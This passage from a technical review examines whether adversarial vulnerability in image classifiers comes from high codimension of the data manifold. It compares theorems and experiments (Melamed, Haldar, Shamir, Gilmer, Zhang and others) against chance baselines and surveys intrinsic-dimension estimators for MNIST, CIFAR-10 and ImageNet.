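where a′ counts the active units that favour the wrong label. If they make up a quarter of all units, the bound is about 45 times the output, which is not much less than the length of the picture in the example above. The proof also requires d − k to be at least 32(h − 1)log(h²d). At CIFAR-10's ambient dimension with k = 30, this permits only about eight hidden units. Melamed and colleagues describe the requirement as a limitation of their proof technique. The theorem is more useful for how the perturbation scales than for its size in a realistic network.

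The theorem gives only limited support to codimension as a predictor of how vulnerability scales. Its formulas depend on the share of directions that are normal, (d − k)/d. With k = 30, this share is 96% for MNIST and 99% for CIFAR-10, which changes the gradient bound by only about 1.5%. So the theorem can help explain why networks are vulnerable on both datasets, but it predicts almost no difference in L2 vulnerability between them.

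If the leftover weights cause the vulnerability, shrinking them should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues prove that reducing the standard deviation of the starting weights from 1/√d to about 1/d limits the normal gradient to 1/√d. For an output of about 1, the perturbation estimated from the gradient is then as long as the picture itself. L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss, has the same effect over time. Each training step multiplies the normal weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the penalty strength. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, they shrink about 78-fold in 87,000 steps, which is enough to reach the same limit when d = 3,072.

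They tested smaller starting weights on three-layer networks, measuring the perturbation needed to change the network's prediction at 200 random points. The datasets were a 28-dimensional sphere of points in a 784-dimensional space and MNIST projected onto the 32 directions in which the digits vary most. On both, smaller starting weights in the first layer increased the perturbation needed by off-manifold and unrestricted attacks but had almost no effect on attacks within the subspace, as the mechanism predicts. However, projecting MNIST removes all variation outside the 32 directions. In the original images, even 86 directions account for only 90% of the variance, so clean training affects many of the weights that the projection leaves unused.

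### Offsets between clusters

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that this source of vulnerability disappears if training continues long enough. They rely on a theorem by Lyu and Li (2020). Once a network fits all its training data, further training brings the loss toward zero and the weights grow without limit, while their direction approaches that of a maximum-margin solution. In such a solution, each unit's weight vector is a weighted sum of training points. If every training point lies in a linear subspace, the sum does too, so it has no component normal to the subspace.

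The leftover weights become negligible compared with the others, though they do not shrink. In the linear example at codimension 2,500, if training raises the margin from 1 to 10 and the normal weights stay the same, the perturbation needed rises from 0.2 to 2. How much this matters depends on how long training runs. Melamed and colleagues point out that the loss gradient becomes extremely small once the outputs are moderately large, so learning nearly stops well before the limit. Haldar and colleagues accept that starting weights may still matter in finite training but do not think these are the main cause.

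They propose a different source of vulnerability. In their model, the data form q clusters, each with one label and each lying near its own k-dimensional flat piece, with all the pieces parallel. A random offset, normally distributed with variance τ² in every coordinate, moves each cluster away from the shared subspace. Most of this offset is in directions normal to the shared subspace. Because all points in a cluster share the same offset and label, the offset helps to predict the label, and standard training gives it weight. An attacker can then exploit that weight by changing only the offset.

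This reverses one part of the linear account, in which the normal weights were dangerous because the data never affected them. Here they are dangerous because the data do affect them. The clusters differ along directions that are normal to each cluster.

Their Theorem 4.2 gives upper limits on the length of the perturbation needed to change the label of a typical new point. In the table, c is the share of clusters that carry the rarer label. The formulas omit constant factors, and the last column assumes τ² = k/d and a codimension much larger than k.

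| Attack | Upper limit | At high codimension |
|---|---|---|
| Off-manifold, L2 | k / (c√(q(d − k)τ²)) | levels off at √k / (c√q) |
| Off-manifold, L∞ | k√(2 log(2(d − k))) / (c(d − k)τ) | goes to zero |
| On-manifold, L2 | √k / (c√(q(2 + τ²))) | levels off at √k / (c√(2q)) |
| On-manifold, L∞ | (√k + τ√(2 log(2k))) / (c(2 + τ²)) | levels off at √k / (2c) |

In L2, the limits for the two kinds of attack are of the same order, so the theorem does not show that off-manifold attacks need smaller perturbations. Only the off-manifold L∞ limit goes to zero. This is largely due to the choice of norm, since spreading a perturbation of fixed L2 length evenly over more coordinates changes each one by less. These are all upper limits, so shorter perturbations may exist in every row.

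With the constants as printed, the theorem's assumptions require an intrinsic dimension of at least about two billion even for two clusters, which is far larger than is realistic. The assumptions also prevent d from growing indefinitely while k stays fixed. At ordinary sizes, support for the claim has to come from experiments.

### Simulations, borders and resolution

Haldar and colleagues first simulated data from their own model, with 1,000 points and an intrinsic dimension of 100. They increased the ambient dimension and recorded how strong an attack had to be to reduce accuracy to 10%. The L2 results followed the predicted trends. When the attack could move in any direction, the share of its perturbation that lay on the manifold fell as the ambient dimension rose. In L∞, the strength needed for on-manifold attacks also fell towards zero, although the theorem's limit levels off. Haldar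 and colleagues attribute this to the random way the simulation embeds the data.

A second simulation kept the ambient dimension at 2,000 and varied the intrinsic dimension. This is a better test of codimension than CIRCLES, because the ambient dimension no longer changes with it. Networks were more robust when the intrinsic dimension was higher and the codimension lower. But the model also places cluster centres at a typical distance of √(2k) from one another before the offsets, so raising k from 100 to 400 doubles that distance. The wider separation alone could account for the improvement.

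Smaller starting weights and L2 regularisation improved robustness only slightly in these simulations. This supports the claim that leftover weights are not the only cause of vulnerability, but it does not refute Melamed and colleagues' findings, because their data have no cluster offsets. The two mechanisms can operate together, and their relative importance depends on how much the data vary in the normal directions.

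Haldar and colleagues then added grey borders to MNIST digits. A three-pixel border enlarges a 28 × 28 image to 34 × 34, which raises the ambient dimension from 784 to 1,156 without changing the distances between images. Convolutional networks trained on images with wider borders were easier to attack. The L2 perturbation needed to fool them fell and then levelled off, in line with the theorem. Robustness to L∞ attacks also fell, both on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images.

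This is good evidence that extra coordinates can make a network more vulnerable even when they carry no information. It is weaker evidence for the cluster offsets in the theorem, because every image has the same border, so the added pixels contain no offsets between clusters. The added vulnerability may arise because a convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image. Filters that learned to detect strokes in digits would also respond to faint strokes that an attacker draws in the border.

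The last experiment used photographs of dogs and churches from ImageNet. Haldar and colleagues rescaled them to 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side. This raised the ambient dimension from 12,288 to 307,200, while their estimates of intrinsic dimension barely changed. They trained a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, at each resolution and averaged the results over 30 random seeds. Accuracy on clean images was about 99% at every resolution, but accuracy under L∞ attacks of up to 16/255 was lower at higher resolutions.

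A fixed L∞ budget allows an L2 change five times as large at 320 pixels per side as at 64. This alone does not explain the result, because the L2 distances between photographs grow by about the same factor. Higher resolution also changes how much of the scene each filter covers and adds fine detail that the network may rely on. The experiment therefore shows that resolution affects this network's vulnerability, but it does not isolate codimension as the cause.

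### When low-dimensional structure helps

Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Robust networks usually lose some accuracy on clean images, but Javanmard and Mehrabi prove that low-dimensional structure can remove this tradeoff. In the simplest version of their model, a hidden vector z with k coordinates comes from one of two Gaussian distributions, one for each label. A d × k matrix W turns z into the observed input x = Wz.

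They study the Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible error on clean data. Its boundary risk is the probability that it classifies a point correctly but an attacker can change the answer within the budget. The boundary risk goes to zero as d grows if

ε × d^(1/2 − 1/p) / σ_min(W) → 0

Here p denotes the norm (p = 2 for L2), and σ_min(W) is the smallest factor by which W stretches any direction in the hidden space.

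In this example, each observed coordinate has variance 1 within a class, and W stretches all hidden directions equally, by a factor of √(d/k). An L2 attack of length 1 on x can therefore move z by at most √(k/d). Suppose the two labels are equally common and the centre of each cloud lies at distance 1 from the boundary. The boundary risk is then 34% when d/k = 1 and 2.5% when d/k = 100, since the attack can move z by at most 1 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

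The improvement comes from the stretching. As d grows, the classifier receives more measurements of the same hidden signal, and the classes move further apart in L2. The example gives no such benefit in L∞, where d cancels out and the condition becomes ε√k → 0. In CIRCLES and PLANES, the added coordinates are all zero, so the classes stay where they were, and the extra coordinates would neither help nor hurt the Bayes-optimal classifier.

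Low-dimensional structure does not protect every classifier. Javanmard and Mehrabi show that a classifier that uses only the first coordinate has a boundary risk above a fixed positive value, whatever k and d are. For linear classifiers, their condition for a vanishing boundary risk contains an extra factor, the length of the whole weight vector divided by the length of its tangent part. Large normal weights increase this factor, which is the unused-weight mechanism again. For example, if the normal weights have length 5 and the tangent weights have length 1, the factor is √26, or about 5.1.

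Adversarial training removes those weights from a linear classifier. Under an L2 attack, the worst perturbation lowers the margin of every training point by ε times the length of the weight vector. Normal weights make the vector longer without improving the score of any training point, so the best solution sets them to zero. Javanmard and Mehrabi prove that the boundary risk of the resulting classifier vanishes under the same condition as for the Bayes-optimal one, even though training uses no information about W. In their simulations with 100 coordinates and 300 training points, the boundary risk fell towards zero as d/k rose, including in three cases where they applied a nonlinear function to each coordinate.

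These results are compatible with those of Melamed and colleagues because they concern different classifiers. Both can apply to the same data, since inputs of the form x = Wz lie on a k-dimensional linear subspace, which is all that Melamed and colleagues assume about the data. As d/k grows, the Bayes-optimal classifier tolerates longer L2 perturbations, but a network with standard training and ordinary starting weights can still fail under a perturbation whose length depends mainly on the network's output.

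It is less clear whether adversarial training also removes the effect of codimension in neural networks. Haldar and colleagues suggest that it should, because the attacked images fill a region with the full dimension of the space and so leave no codimension. They do not prove this, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's results on PLANES are evidence against it. Their adversarially trained networks became more vulnerable as codimension rose, even though the data allowed a simple robust solution. A linear classifier that uses only the coordinate separating the two squares withstands every L2 perturbation shorter than 1, at any codimension, and adversarial training of a linear model would find it for any budget below 1.

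## Do adversarial perturbations leave the data manifold?

Unused weights and cluster offsets can explain adversarial examples only if real attacks push images off the data manifold. Several groups have tested this by comparing a perturbation's direction with the manifold's tangent and normal directions at the image. Their results are easy to misread because almost every direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly normal to a low-dimensional surface.

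### Angles on CIRCLES

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell measured the angle between each perturbation and the normal space, the set of directions perpendicular to the manifold at that point. An angle of 0° means the perturbation is perpendicular to the manifold, and 90° means it is tangent to it. They attacked networks trained on CIRCLES with the one-step fast gradient sign method, using an L2 budget of 1, and averaged the results over 20 retrainings. At every codimension they tried, at least 88% of the perturbations lay within 10° of the normal space. They took this as evidence that attacks exploit the many directions off the manifold.

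They give no chance baseline, but one is easy to calculate. A circle has one tangent direction, so a perturbation lies within 10° of the normal space if its tangent component is less than sin 10°, or 17%, of its length. For a random direction in d dimensions, the tangent component is typically about 1/√d of the length, so random directions get closer to the normal space as d increases.

| Codimension | Perturbations within 10° of normal | Random directions within 10° (calculated) |
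|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

At codimensions 1 and 10, adversarial perturbations are clearly closer to the manifold's normal directions than random directions are. At codimension 100 the difference is small. At 500 the perturbations are no closer than random directions and, if anything, are farther away, since 7% of them are more than 10° from normal, compared with about 0.01% of random directions.

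The result at codimension 1 would be expected even with the best possible boundary, the circle of radius 2. The only normal direction there is the radial one, which leads straight to the other circle, so the perturbations would be exactly normal. At higher codimensions, the normal space also contains the unused coordinates, and the angle does not distinguish between these and the radial direction. A better test would measure the share of each perturbation that lies in the unused coordinates.

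For images, the angle between an attack and the manifold is almost useless by itself, because even a random direction is nearly normal to the manifold. The tangent part of a random direction is about √(k/d) of its length, where k is the dimension of the manifold and d is the dimension of the input space. For CIFAR-10, if k is near 25, this is 9%, which puts a random direction about 5° from normal. A valid test must therefore compare the tangent fraction of an attack with √(k/d). If the test instead divides the length of on-manifold attacks by the length of unrestricted ones, the ratio expected by chance is about √(d/k), by Fawzi and colleagues' result for linear classifiers.

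### The dimpled manifold model

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel argue that training brings the decision boundary close to the whole image manifold, then bends it into shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. A picture of a cat is then a tiny distance from a region labelled "guacamole" in a direction perpendicular to the manifold, although real pictures of guacamole are far away along the manifold.

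They observed this in a two-layer network trained on points from a flat square inside a cube. Because the square sits at height 0.5, the weights on the vertical coordinate affect every training point's score, so training can change them, unlike the unused weights of a linear classifier. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from the test images to the boundary fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated, as the model predicts, but the distance alone does not show which direction the boundary approached from.

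For real images, the tangent directions came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into k numbers and then reconstructs it. Changing each number slightly gives k directions in which the reconstruction can vary, with k = 16 for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet. The experiments split L2 perturbations from PGD into tangent and normal parts, and also included PGD runs with every step confined to tangent directions or to normal directions.

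| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of perturbation ÷ length of its tangent part | 3.7 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Mean length, unrestricted attack | 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.149 |
| Mean length, off-manifold attack | 1.05 | 0.305 | 0.152 |
| Mean length, on-manifold attack | 3.68 | 1.87 | 0.849 |
| On-manifold length ÷ unrestricted length | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Chance value for both ratios, √(d/k) | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |

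A first-row ratio above the chance value would mean that adversarial perturbations lie more in normal directions than random ones do. Only CIFAR-10 has such a ratio, and the tendency is slight. On MNIST, the tangent part of the perturbation is nearly twice as long as for a random direction. Shamir and colleagues suggest this may be because even a linear classifier can separate the digits.

The attack lengths follow the same pattern. On-manifold attacks had to be roughly four to six times as long as unrestricted ones, but they were longer than expected by chance only on CIFAR-10, so the difference is weaker evidence for the dimpled model than it looks. Off-manifold attacks were barely longer than unrestricted ones, which is also expected by chance when an attacker gives up only k of the d directions.

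Shamir and colleagues also report that the tangent part alone produced 8%, 4% and 2% of the attack's effect on the network's scores. If the network is nearly linear close to the image and the attack follows the gradient, these figures should equal the squares of the tangent part's shares of the attack's length. Those squares are about 7%, 3% and 3%. The small effect therefore follows from the small length and is not independent evidence that networks rely on normal directions.

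The tangent and normal parts looked different. In an attack that changed the classifier's label from 8 to 2, the tangent part faintly opened the loops of the 8, and in one that changed it from plane to ship, the tangent part tinted the grass blue like the sea. The normal parts looked like noise. So the autoencoder found directions that are meaningful to people, even though the attacks generally didn't avoid those directions more than expected by chance.

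The tangent directions may still be inaccurate, because Shamir and colleagues computed them at each image's reconstruction instead of at the image. The average distance between the two was 7.88 for CIFAR-10 and 38.8 for ImageNet, or about 26 and 260 times the length of the attacks. The mean squared errors they report imply smaller distances, but these are still longer than the attacks on both datasets. They also trained the autoencoder on only two classes from each dataset.

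### Newer measurements

In *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) compared the direction of the loss gradient with chance. They studied attacks that use a trained face classifier to reconstruct typical images of a person. A separate network generates the candidate images, and its derivatives give the tangent directions at each one. For classifiers with standard training, the share of the gradient along the tangent directions was only slightly above the chance level of √(k/d), at both low and high resolution.

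A short L2 attack also moves along a loss gradient, so it probably leaves the manifold as random noise does, because so few directions stay on it. The evidence is indirect because Peng and colleagues measured gradients at generated images and for a different kind of attack.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found evidence in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* that nearby errors exist in many directions. For 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next. When they sampled random directions between these, the boundary was usually not much farther away. They could count only the sampled directions that reached the boundary before a pixel value left its legal range.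 For the network with standard training, at least 40% did.

Paiton and colleagues' results do not separate tangent from normal directions, but counting dimensions limits how many can be tangent. If k is about 25, at most 25 of the 50 perpendicular directions can be tangent, and the 50-dimensional space they span must contain at least 25 dimensions that are exactly normal. The boundary is therefore very likely to be close in many normal directions, even if estimates of the tangent space are inaccurate. This supports the claim that an attacker has many ways off the manifold, but it does not show that those ways are shorter than expected by chance.

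Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, may give better tangent directions than autoencoders. *Landing with the Score* (2025) proves that, for data on a smooth manifold, an ideal diffusion model's denoising step moves a nearby point approximately to the closest point on the manifold. The derivative of that step approximates projection onto the tangent space. Both approximations become exact as the noise level goes to zero. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) notes that, in practice, a trained model at zero noise is usually unreliable for points off the manifold, such as images altered by an off-manifold attack.

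Recent work with diffusion models has mostly measured other quantities. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, studied purification, in which a diffusion model processes an attacked image before the classifier sees it. With a common sampling method, purification increased the average L2 distance from the original image from 1.1 to 3.6. When Liu and Wei held the model's internal randomness fixed, purification shrank a neighbourhood around an image from radius 1.0 to 0.24. They attribute this shrinkage to compression in off-manifold directions, with on-manifold changes largely preserved.

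Models that compressed more also gained more robustness, which suggests that the off-manifold part of an attack causes much of its effect. This result does not show that attacks point in normal directions more than chance would predict, because random noise is also mostly off-manifold.

*GeoDetect* (2026) examines how CLIP, a network that maps images and captions into a shared space, represents attacked images. Their representations shifted towards directions that are rare among clean images. This shift could help detect attacks, but it doesn't show that the images left the data manifold, because an image's representation can move far even if its pixels stay close to the manifold.

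### Errors on the manifold itself

Attacks can also succeed without leaving the manifold. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to separate two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. Each sphere has an intrinsic dimension of 499, so its codimension is only 1. One network, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million random test points.

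A version of PGD that returned the point to its sphere after every step still found errors in the classifier. These errors were an average of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In separate runs with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

Gilmer and colleagues explain this with a theorem that applies to any classifier. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

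Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √d

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The errors are farthest from everything else when they form a single round cap, but nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, so even a small cap reaches almost that far. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a limit of 0.10. Doubling that distance would require an error rate of about two in a million. Across 60 networks of three designs, the measured distances were close to this limit.

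On this account, a tiny rate of ordinary error is enough to make a classifier vulnerable, even without high codimension. But the experiment searched only on the sphere, so it does not show that on-manifold errors are the closest ones. The spheres are 0.3 apart, so even the best boundary is only 0.15 from the inner sphere in the normal direction, which is less than the 0.18 that the on-manifold attack needed.

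Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reply that these spheres were under-sampled. They say that on their own densely sampled data, adversarial examples exist even when the network classifies the whole manifold correctly. The spheres were under-sampled by the standard of Theorem 3. About 25 million of the training points lay on the inner sphere, so a typical point there was about 1.2 from its nearest sample. The nearest-neighbour guarantee holds only if the covering radius is below 0.3, which would require more than 10^260 samples.

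No training set could meet that requirement, and real image datasets probably don't meet Theorem 3's condition either, so the reply does not rule out on-manifold errors as an explanation for adversarial examples in photographs. Separating the spheres also does not require dense sampling. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network, whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, on the same 50 million points, and it separated the spheres perfectly. When trained on only one million points, the network learned an ellipsoid with the wrong length along most of its 500 axes, but it made no errors on 20 million test points.

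An adversarial image that stays on the manifold might have appeared in the test set, so a mistake on it is an ordinary generalisation error. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) reached this conclusion in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, using generative models to search for on-manifold attacks on small image datasets. In Shamir and colleagues' summary of the paper, ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold. The two kinds may therefore need different remedies, since better generalisation would reduce on-manifold errors but not necessarily off-manifold ones.

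*NatADiff* (2025) reports a similar link to test errors. It uses a diffusion model to generate images that a classifier gets wrong, by steering generation towards the region where two classes meet. In a plot of their features, these images formed clusters between the clean images of the two classes. The paper compares the generated images to natural test errors, in which a classifier is thought to rely on misleading context instead of the object.

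### Perturbations that carry class information

If perturbations only exploited meaningless directions, a network could learn nothing useful from them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Shamir and colleagues describe a simplified version with two classes, cats and guacamole:

1. Train one network on correctly labelled images.
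2. Use it to alter every cat until the network answers "guacamole", and every guacamole until it answers "cat".
3. Train a second network from scratch on the altered images only, with these wrong answers as their labels.
4. Test the second network on clean, unaltered images.

Every training label in step 3 looks wrong to a person, yet the second network classified clean test images with good accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to "non-robust" features, which are patterns in images that help predict the class but that people do not notice. In their account, the attack inserts the target class's patterns, and the second network learns them.

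The linear account of unused weights predicts the opposite result. Suppose all normal coordinates are zero in every clean image, and the attack changes only those coordinates. The second network can then learn both the pattern in the normal coordinates and a reversed rule for the visible content, since every altered cat has the label "guacamole". On clean images the normal coordinates are zero, so only the reversed rule applies and the network should get most of them wrong. Unused weights therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

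Haldar and colleagues' cluster offsets fit the result better because, under that account, clean images contain the information that the attack alters. If the second network relies more on the offsets than on the visible content, it will label clean images correctly.

Shamir and colleagues offer another explanation. The first network's boundary lies a distance s below the cat images and s above the guacamole images, and the attack moves each image by 2s, across the boundary. The second network's boundary first settles on these shifted images, then moves by s to fit their new labels, ending roughly where the first boundary was. This explanation depends on how a curved boundary develops during training, and they support it with a diagram rather than a separate experiment. They consider it compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' account and suggest that off-manifold directions correspond to non-robust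 features.

### Splitting the risk in two

The evidence so far shows errors both on and off the manifold. One might hope to measure each kind separately and add them up, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*, prove that this can miss almost all of the vulnerability. They define each risk as the probability that a random data point has a certain kind of error:

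- standard risk: the classifier gets the point itself wrong
- in-manifold risk: it gets some point of the manifold within the budget wrong
- normal risk: its answer is wrong after some perturbation within the budget that is exactly normal at the data point

For L2 perturbations and a small enough budget ε, they prove that

adversarial risk(ε) ≤ standard risk + normal risk(ε) + in-manifold risk(2ε) + nearby-normal risk(ε)

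The last term covers points that have no normal or in-manifold error but lie close to a point that has a normal error. Suppose an attack moves a data point x to x′, and let p be the point of the manifold closest to x′. Since x′ is within ε of x, p is within ε of x′ and so within 2ε of x. If the classifier is wrong at p, the error counts towards the in-manifold risk. The step from p to x′ is normal to the manifold, so if the classifier is right at p but wrong at x′, p has a normal error even though x may have none.

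Zhang and colleagues give an example in which this last term accounts for nearly all the risk. The data fill a line segment of length 1 in a plane, and every point has the same correct label. The decision boundary lies far above and below most of the segment, but comes within ε/2 of it at n narrow slots, which together take up 1/n of the length. With ε = 0.1 and n = 100, the standard and in-manifold risks are both zero and the normal risk is 1%, but the adversarial risk is 100%. Every point is within 0.01 of a slot, so an attacker can cross the boundary there by moving the point slightly along the segment as well as away from it.

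These attacks are only a few degrees from the normal direction, so a test that allows only exactly normal perturbations would miss nearly all of them. Zhang and colleagues also prove that if the normal risk is exactly zero, the nearby-normal term disappears and only standard and in-manifold errors remain. In the example, though, reducing the normal risk to 1% leaves every data point vulnerable.

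## Can codimension and coverage be estimated from a dataset?

The covering theorems and the tests of attack directions both start from a known manifold, but nobody knows the manifold of real photographs. Researchers have to infer its intrinsic dimension k, and how densely the data fill it, from a finite set of points. Since the ambient dimension d is known, any estimate of k also gives an estimate of the codimension, d − k.

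### Dimension at a single point

Some pictures can vary in more ways than others, so *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) treats the data as a union of separate manifolds. It defines the local intrinsic dimension of a point as the dimension of the manifold that contains it. If a dataset consists of a sheet of paper and a separate piece of string, the local intrinsic dimension is 2 on the sheet and 1 on the string. This dimension depends on the dataset as well as the point, since the same position in space could be on a string in one dataset and on a sheet in another.

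A point that lies off every piece has no local intrinsic dimension in this sense. Detectors of adversarial inputs define it more loosely, as the rate at which the amount of data in a ball around the point increases with the ball's radius. This definition applies at any point.

### Local PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions in which a cloud of points varies most, and the variance along each. Local PCA applies this to one data point and its nearest neighbours. If this neighbourhood is small enough, a k-dimensional manifold is nearly flat there, so k of the variances should be large and the rest close to zero. The number of large variances is the estimate of k.

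The user has to choose a cut-off for "large" and the number of neighbours. A point and its m neighbours span at most m directions, so finding 25 dimensions takes at least 25 neighbours. A patch large enough to contain them may not be flat. For example, a short arc of a circle looks like a straight line, but a long one extends in two directions.

Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, tested dimension estimators on a curve that twists through all the directions of a 100-dimensional space. The curve's intrinsic dimension is 1, but local PCA gave an estimate of 32, and a version of PCA that uses the whole dataset gave 98.

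### Distances to neighbours

On a k-dimensional manifold, doubling the radius of a small ball multiplies the number of data points inside it by about 2^k. The Levina–Bickel maximum-likelihood estimator finds the k that best fits this growth. Let T_j(x) be the distance from x to its j-th nearest neighbour, and m the number of neighbours. The estimate at x is

k̂(x) = [ (1/(m − 1)) × Σ log(T_m(x) / T_j(x)) ]^(−1), with the sum from j = 1 to m − 1

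The formula follows from the growth law. If the density is constant inside the ball of radius T_m, the chance that a point in the ball lies within distance t of x is (t/T_m)^k. The logarithm of the ratio of T_m to the point's distance from x then averages 1/k. The estimator averages these logarithms over the neighbours closer than T_m and takes the reciprocal. For example, if the four nearest neighbours lie at distances 9.0, 9.4, 9.7 and 10.0, the three logarithms average 0.066, and the estimate is about 15.

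*The Intrinsic Manifolds of Radiological Images and their Role in Deep Learning* (2022) explicitly states the assumption that density is constant. A small m keeps the ball small but makes each estimate noisy. A common compromise is m = 20, as in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024).

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) combines the estimates into one number for a whole dataset by averaging their inverses and then inverting the average. If the estimates at two points are 10 and 50, the plain average is 30, but the average of 1/10 and 1/50 is 0.06, which inverts to 16.7. This limits the influence of a few points whose neighbours lie at nearly equal distances.

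TwoNN uses only the two nearest neighbours. Let μ be the ratio T_2/T_1. Given the distance to the second neighbour, the first is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of that radius, so the chance that the ratio exceeds μ is μ^(−k). The share of points with a ratio of at most μ is therefore

F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−k)

Rearranging gives −log(1 − F) = k log μ, so a plot of −log(1 − F) against log μ should be a straight line through the origin. Its slope is the estimate of k.

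The median ratio is 2^(1/k), which is 1.41 for k = 2, but 1.028 for k = 25 and 1.023 for k = 30. Any distortion that lowers the typical ratio by about half a percent therefore raises the estimate from 25 to 30. This is a bigger problem than random error, which is only about 0.1 for an estimate near 25 with 50,000 images.

### Diffusion models

To remove noise from an image, a diffusion model learns the score, which is the direction in which the density of noisy data rises fastest. Near the manifold and at low noise, it points towards the closest point of the manifold, which is a normal direction. Stanczuk and colleagues' estimator counts how many such directions there are:

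1. Take an image and make 4d copies of it, each with a little random noise.
2. Compute the score at every copy and collect the resulting vectors in a matrix.
3. Compute the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the vectors extend in each of d perpendicular directions.
4. Find the largest drop between consecutive singular values. The directions before the drop are normal, and the number after it is the estimate of k.

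They repeat this for many images and report the highest estimate, because the theory and their experiments suggest it is the most accurate.

Kamkari and colleagues' estimator, FLIPD, measures how quickly the density at a data point falls as the noise level σ rises. Noise spreads the data in all d directions. In the k tangent directions, a point regains from its neighbours what it loses to them, so only the d − k normal directions lower the density, which is proportional to σ^(−(d − k)). For a wire in a room, where the codimension is 2, doubling the noise cuts the density to a quarter. The slope of the log-density against log σ is minus the codimension. In terms of the score s, this gives

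k ≈ d + σ² × [ div s(x) + ‖s(x)‖² ]

Here div s is the sum of the rates at which each coordinate of s changes along its own axis. If the data are spread evenly over a flat manifold, the score on the manifold is zero and its divergence is −(d − k)/σ², so the formula gives exactly k. An earlier method, LIDL, needed a separate model for each of several noise levels to find the slope, while FLIPD needs only one diffusion model.

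FLIPD estimates dimension more accurately than local PCA on some synthetic datasets and less accurately on others. For a mixture of curved pieces with dimensions 10, 25 and 50 in a 100-dimensional space, FLIPD's average error was 3.9 and local PCA's was 6.8. For flat pieces with dimensions 10, 80 and 200 in an 800-dimensional space, FLIPD's average error was 14.3 and local PCA's was 0.01. FLIPD ranked the points perfectly by dimension in every mixture for which Kamkari and colleagues report a ranking score in their main comparison, even where its estimates were off.

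### Estimates for image datasets

The table gives estimates of k for three standard datasets. Pope and colleagues used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at 224 × 224 pixels.

| Method | MNIST (d = 784) | CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) | ImageNet (d = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local PCA, Haldar and colleagues | 38 | 9 | – |
| Maximum likelihood, m = 5, Haldar and colleagues | 13.4 | 27.7 | – |
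| TwoNN, Haldar and colleagues | 14.9 | 31.7 | – |
| Maximum likelihood, m = 3 to 20, Pope and colleagues | 7–13 | 13–26 | 26–43 |
| TwoNN, Pope and colleagues | 15 | 11 | – |
| GeoMLE, Pope and colleagues | 25 | 96 | – |
| Diffusion, normal directions, Stanczuk and colleagues | 66–152, by digit | – | – |
| Diffusion, FLIPD, Kamkari and colleagues | about 130 | – | – |

GeoMLE is a version of maximum likelihood estimation meant to correct for uneven density and curvature. Pope and colleagues distrust it because it badly overestimated the dimension of synthetic images.

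The methods give different answers about which dataset has the higher dimension. Maximum likelihood gives CIFAR-10 a higher dimension than MNIST, while local PCA gives it a much lower one. TwoNN has produced both orderings in different studies.

Near-duplicate photographs might explain the two TwoNN results for CIFAR-10, though neither paper investigates this. If k were 25, only about two of 50,000 images should have a second neighbour more than 1.5 times as far away as the first. A near-duplicate makes the first distance tiny, so the ratio of the second distance to the first becomes very large. A modest number of such pairs could flatten the fitted line and lower the estimate, depending on how the user treats extreme ratios.

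Pope and colleagues' maximum-likelihood estimates rise with m, but most of that rise seems to come from dividing by m − 2 instead of the m − 1 in their printed formula. This would halve the estimate at m = 3, lower it by a quarter at m = 5 and barely change it at m = 20. Correcting for this changes their CIFAR-10 estimates from 13, 21, 25 and 26 to 26, 28, 28 and 27. The value at m = 5 then agrees with Haldar and colleagues' 27.7. The same correction would put the ImageNet estimates between about 45 and 52.

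On MNIST, the larger disagreement is between estimates from diffusion models and those from neighbour distances, which differ by a factor of about ten. To test their diffusion estimate, Stanczuk and colleagues trained autoencoders that compress digits into different numbers of values. The reconstruction error fell steeply up to about 152 values, then levelled off. They conclude that maximum likelihood, which uses neighbour distances and gives about 13, misses most of the dimensions. The test supports a high estimate, but the extra values may record only fine details of the strokes. Whether those details count as dimensions depends on the scale of variation that matters.

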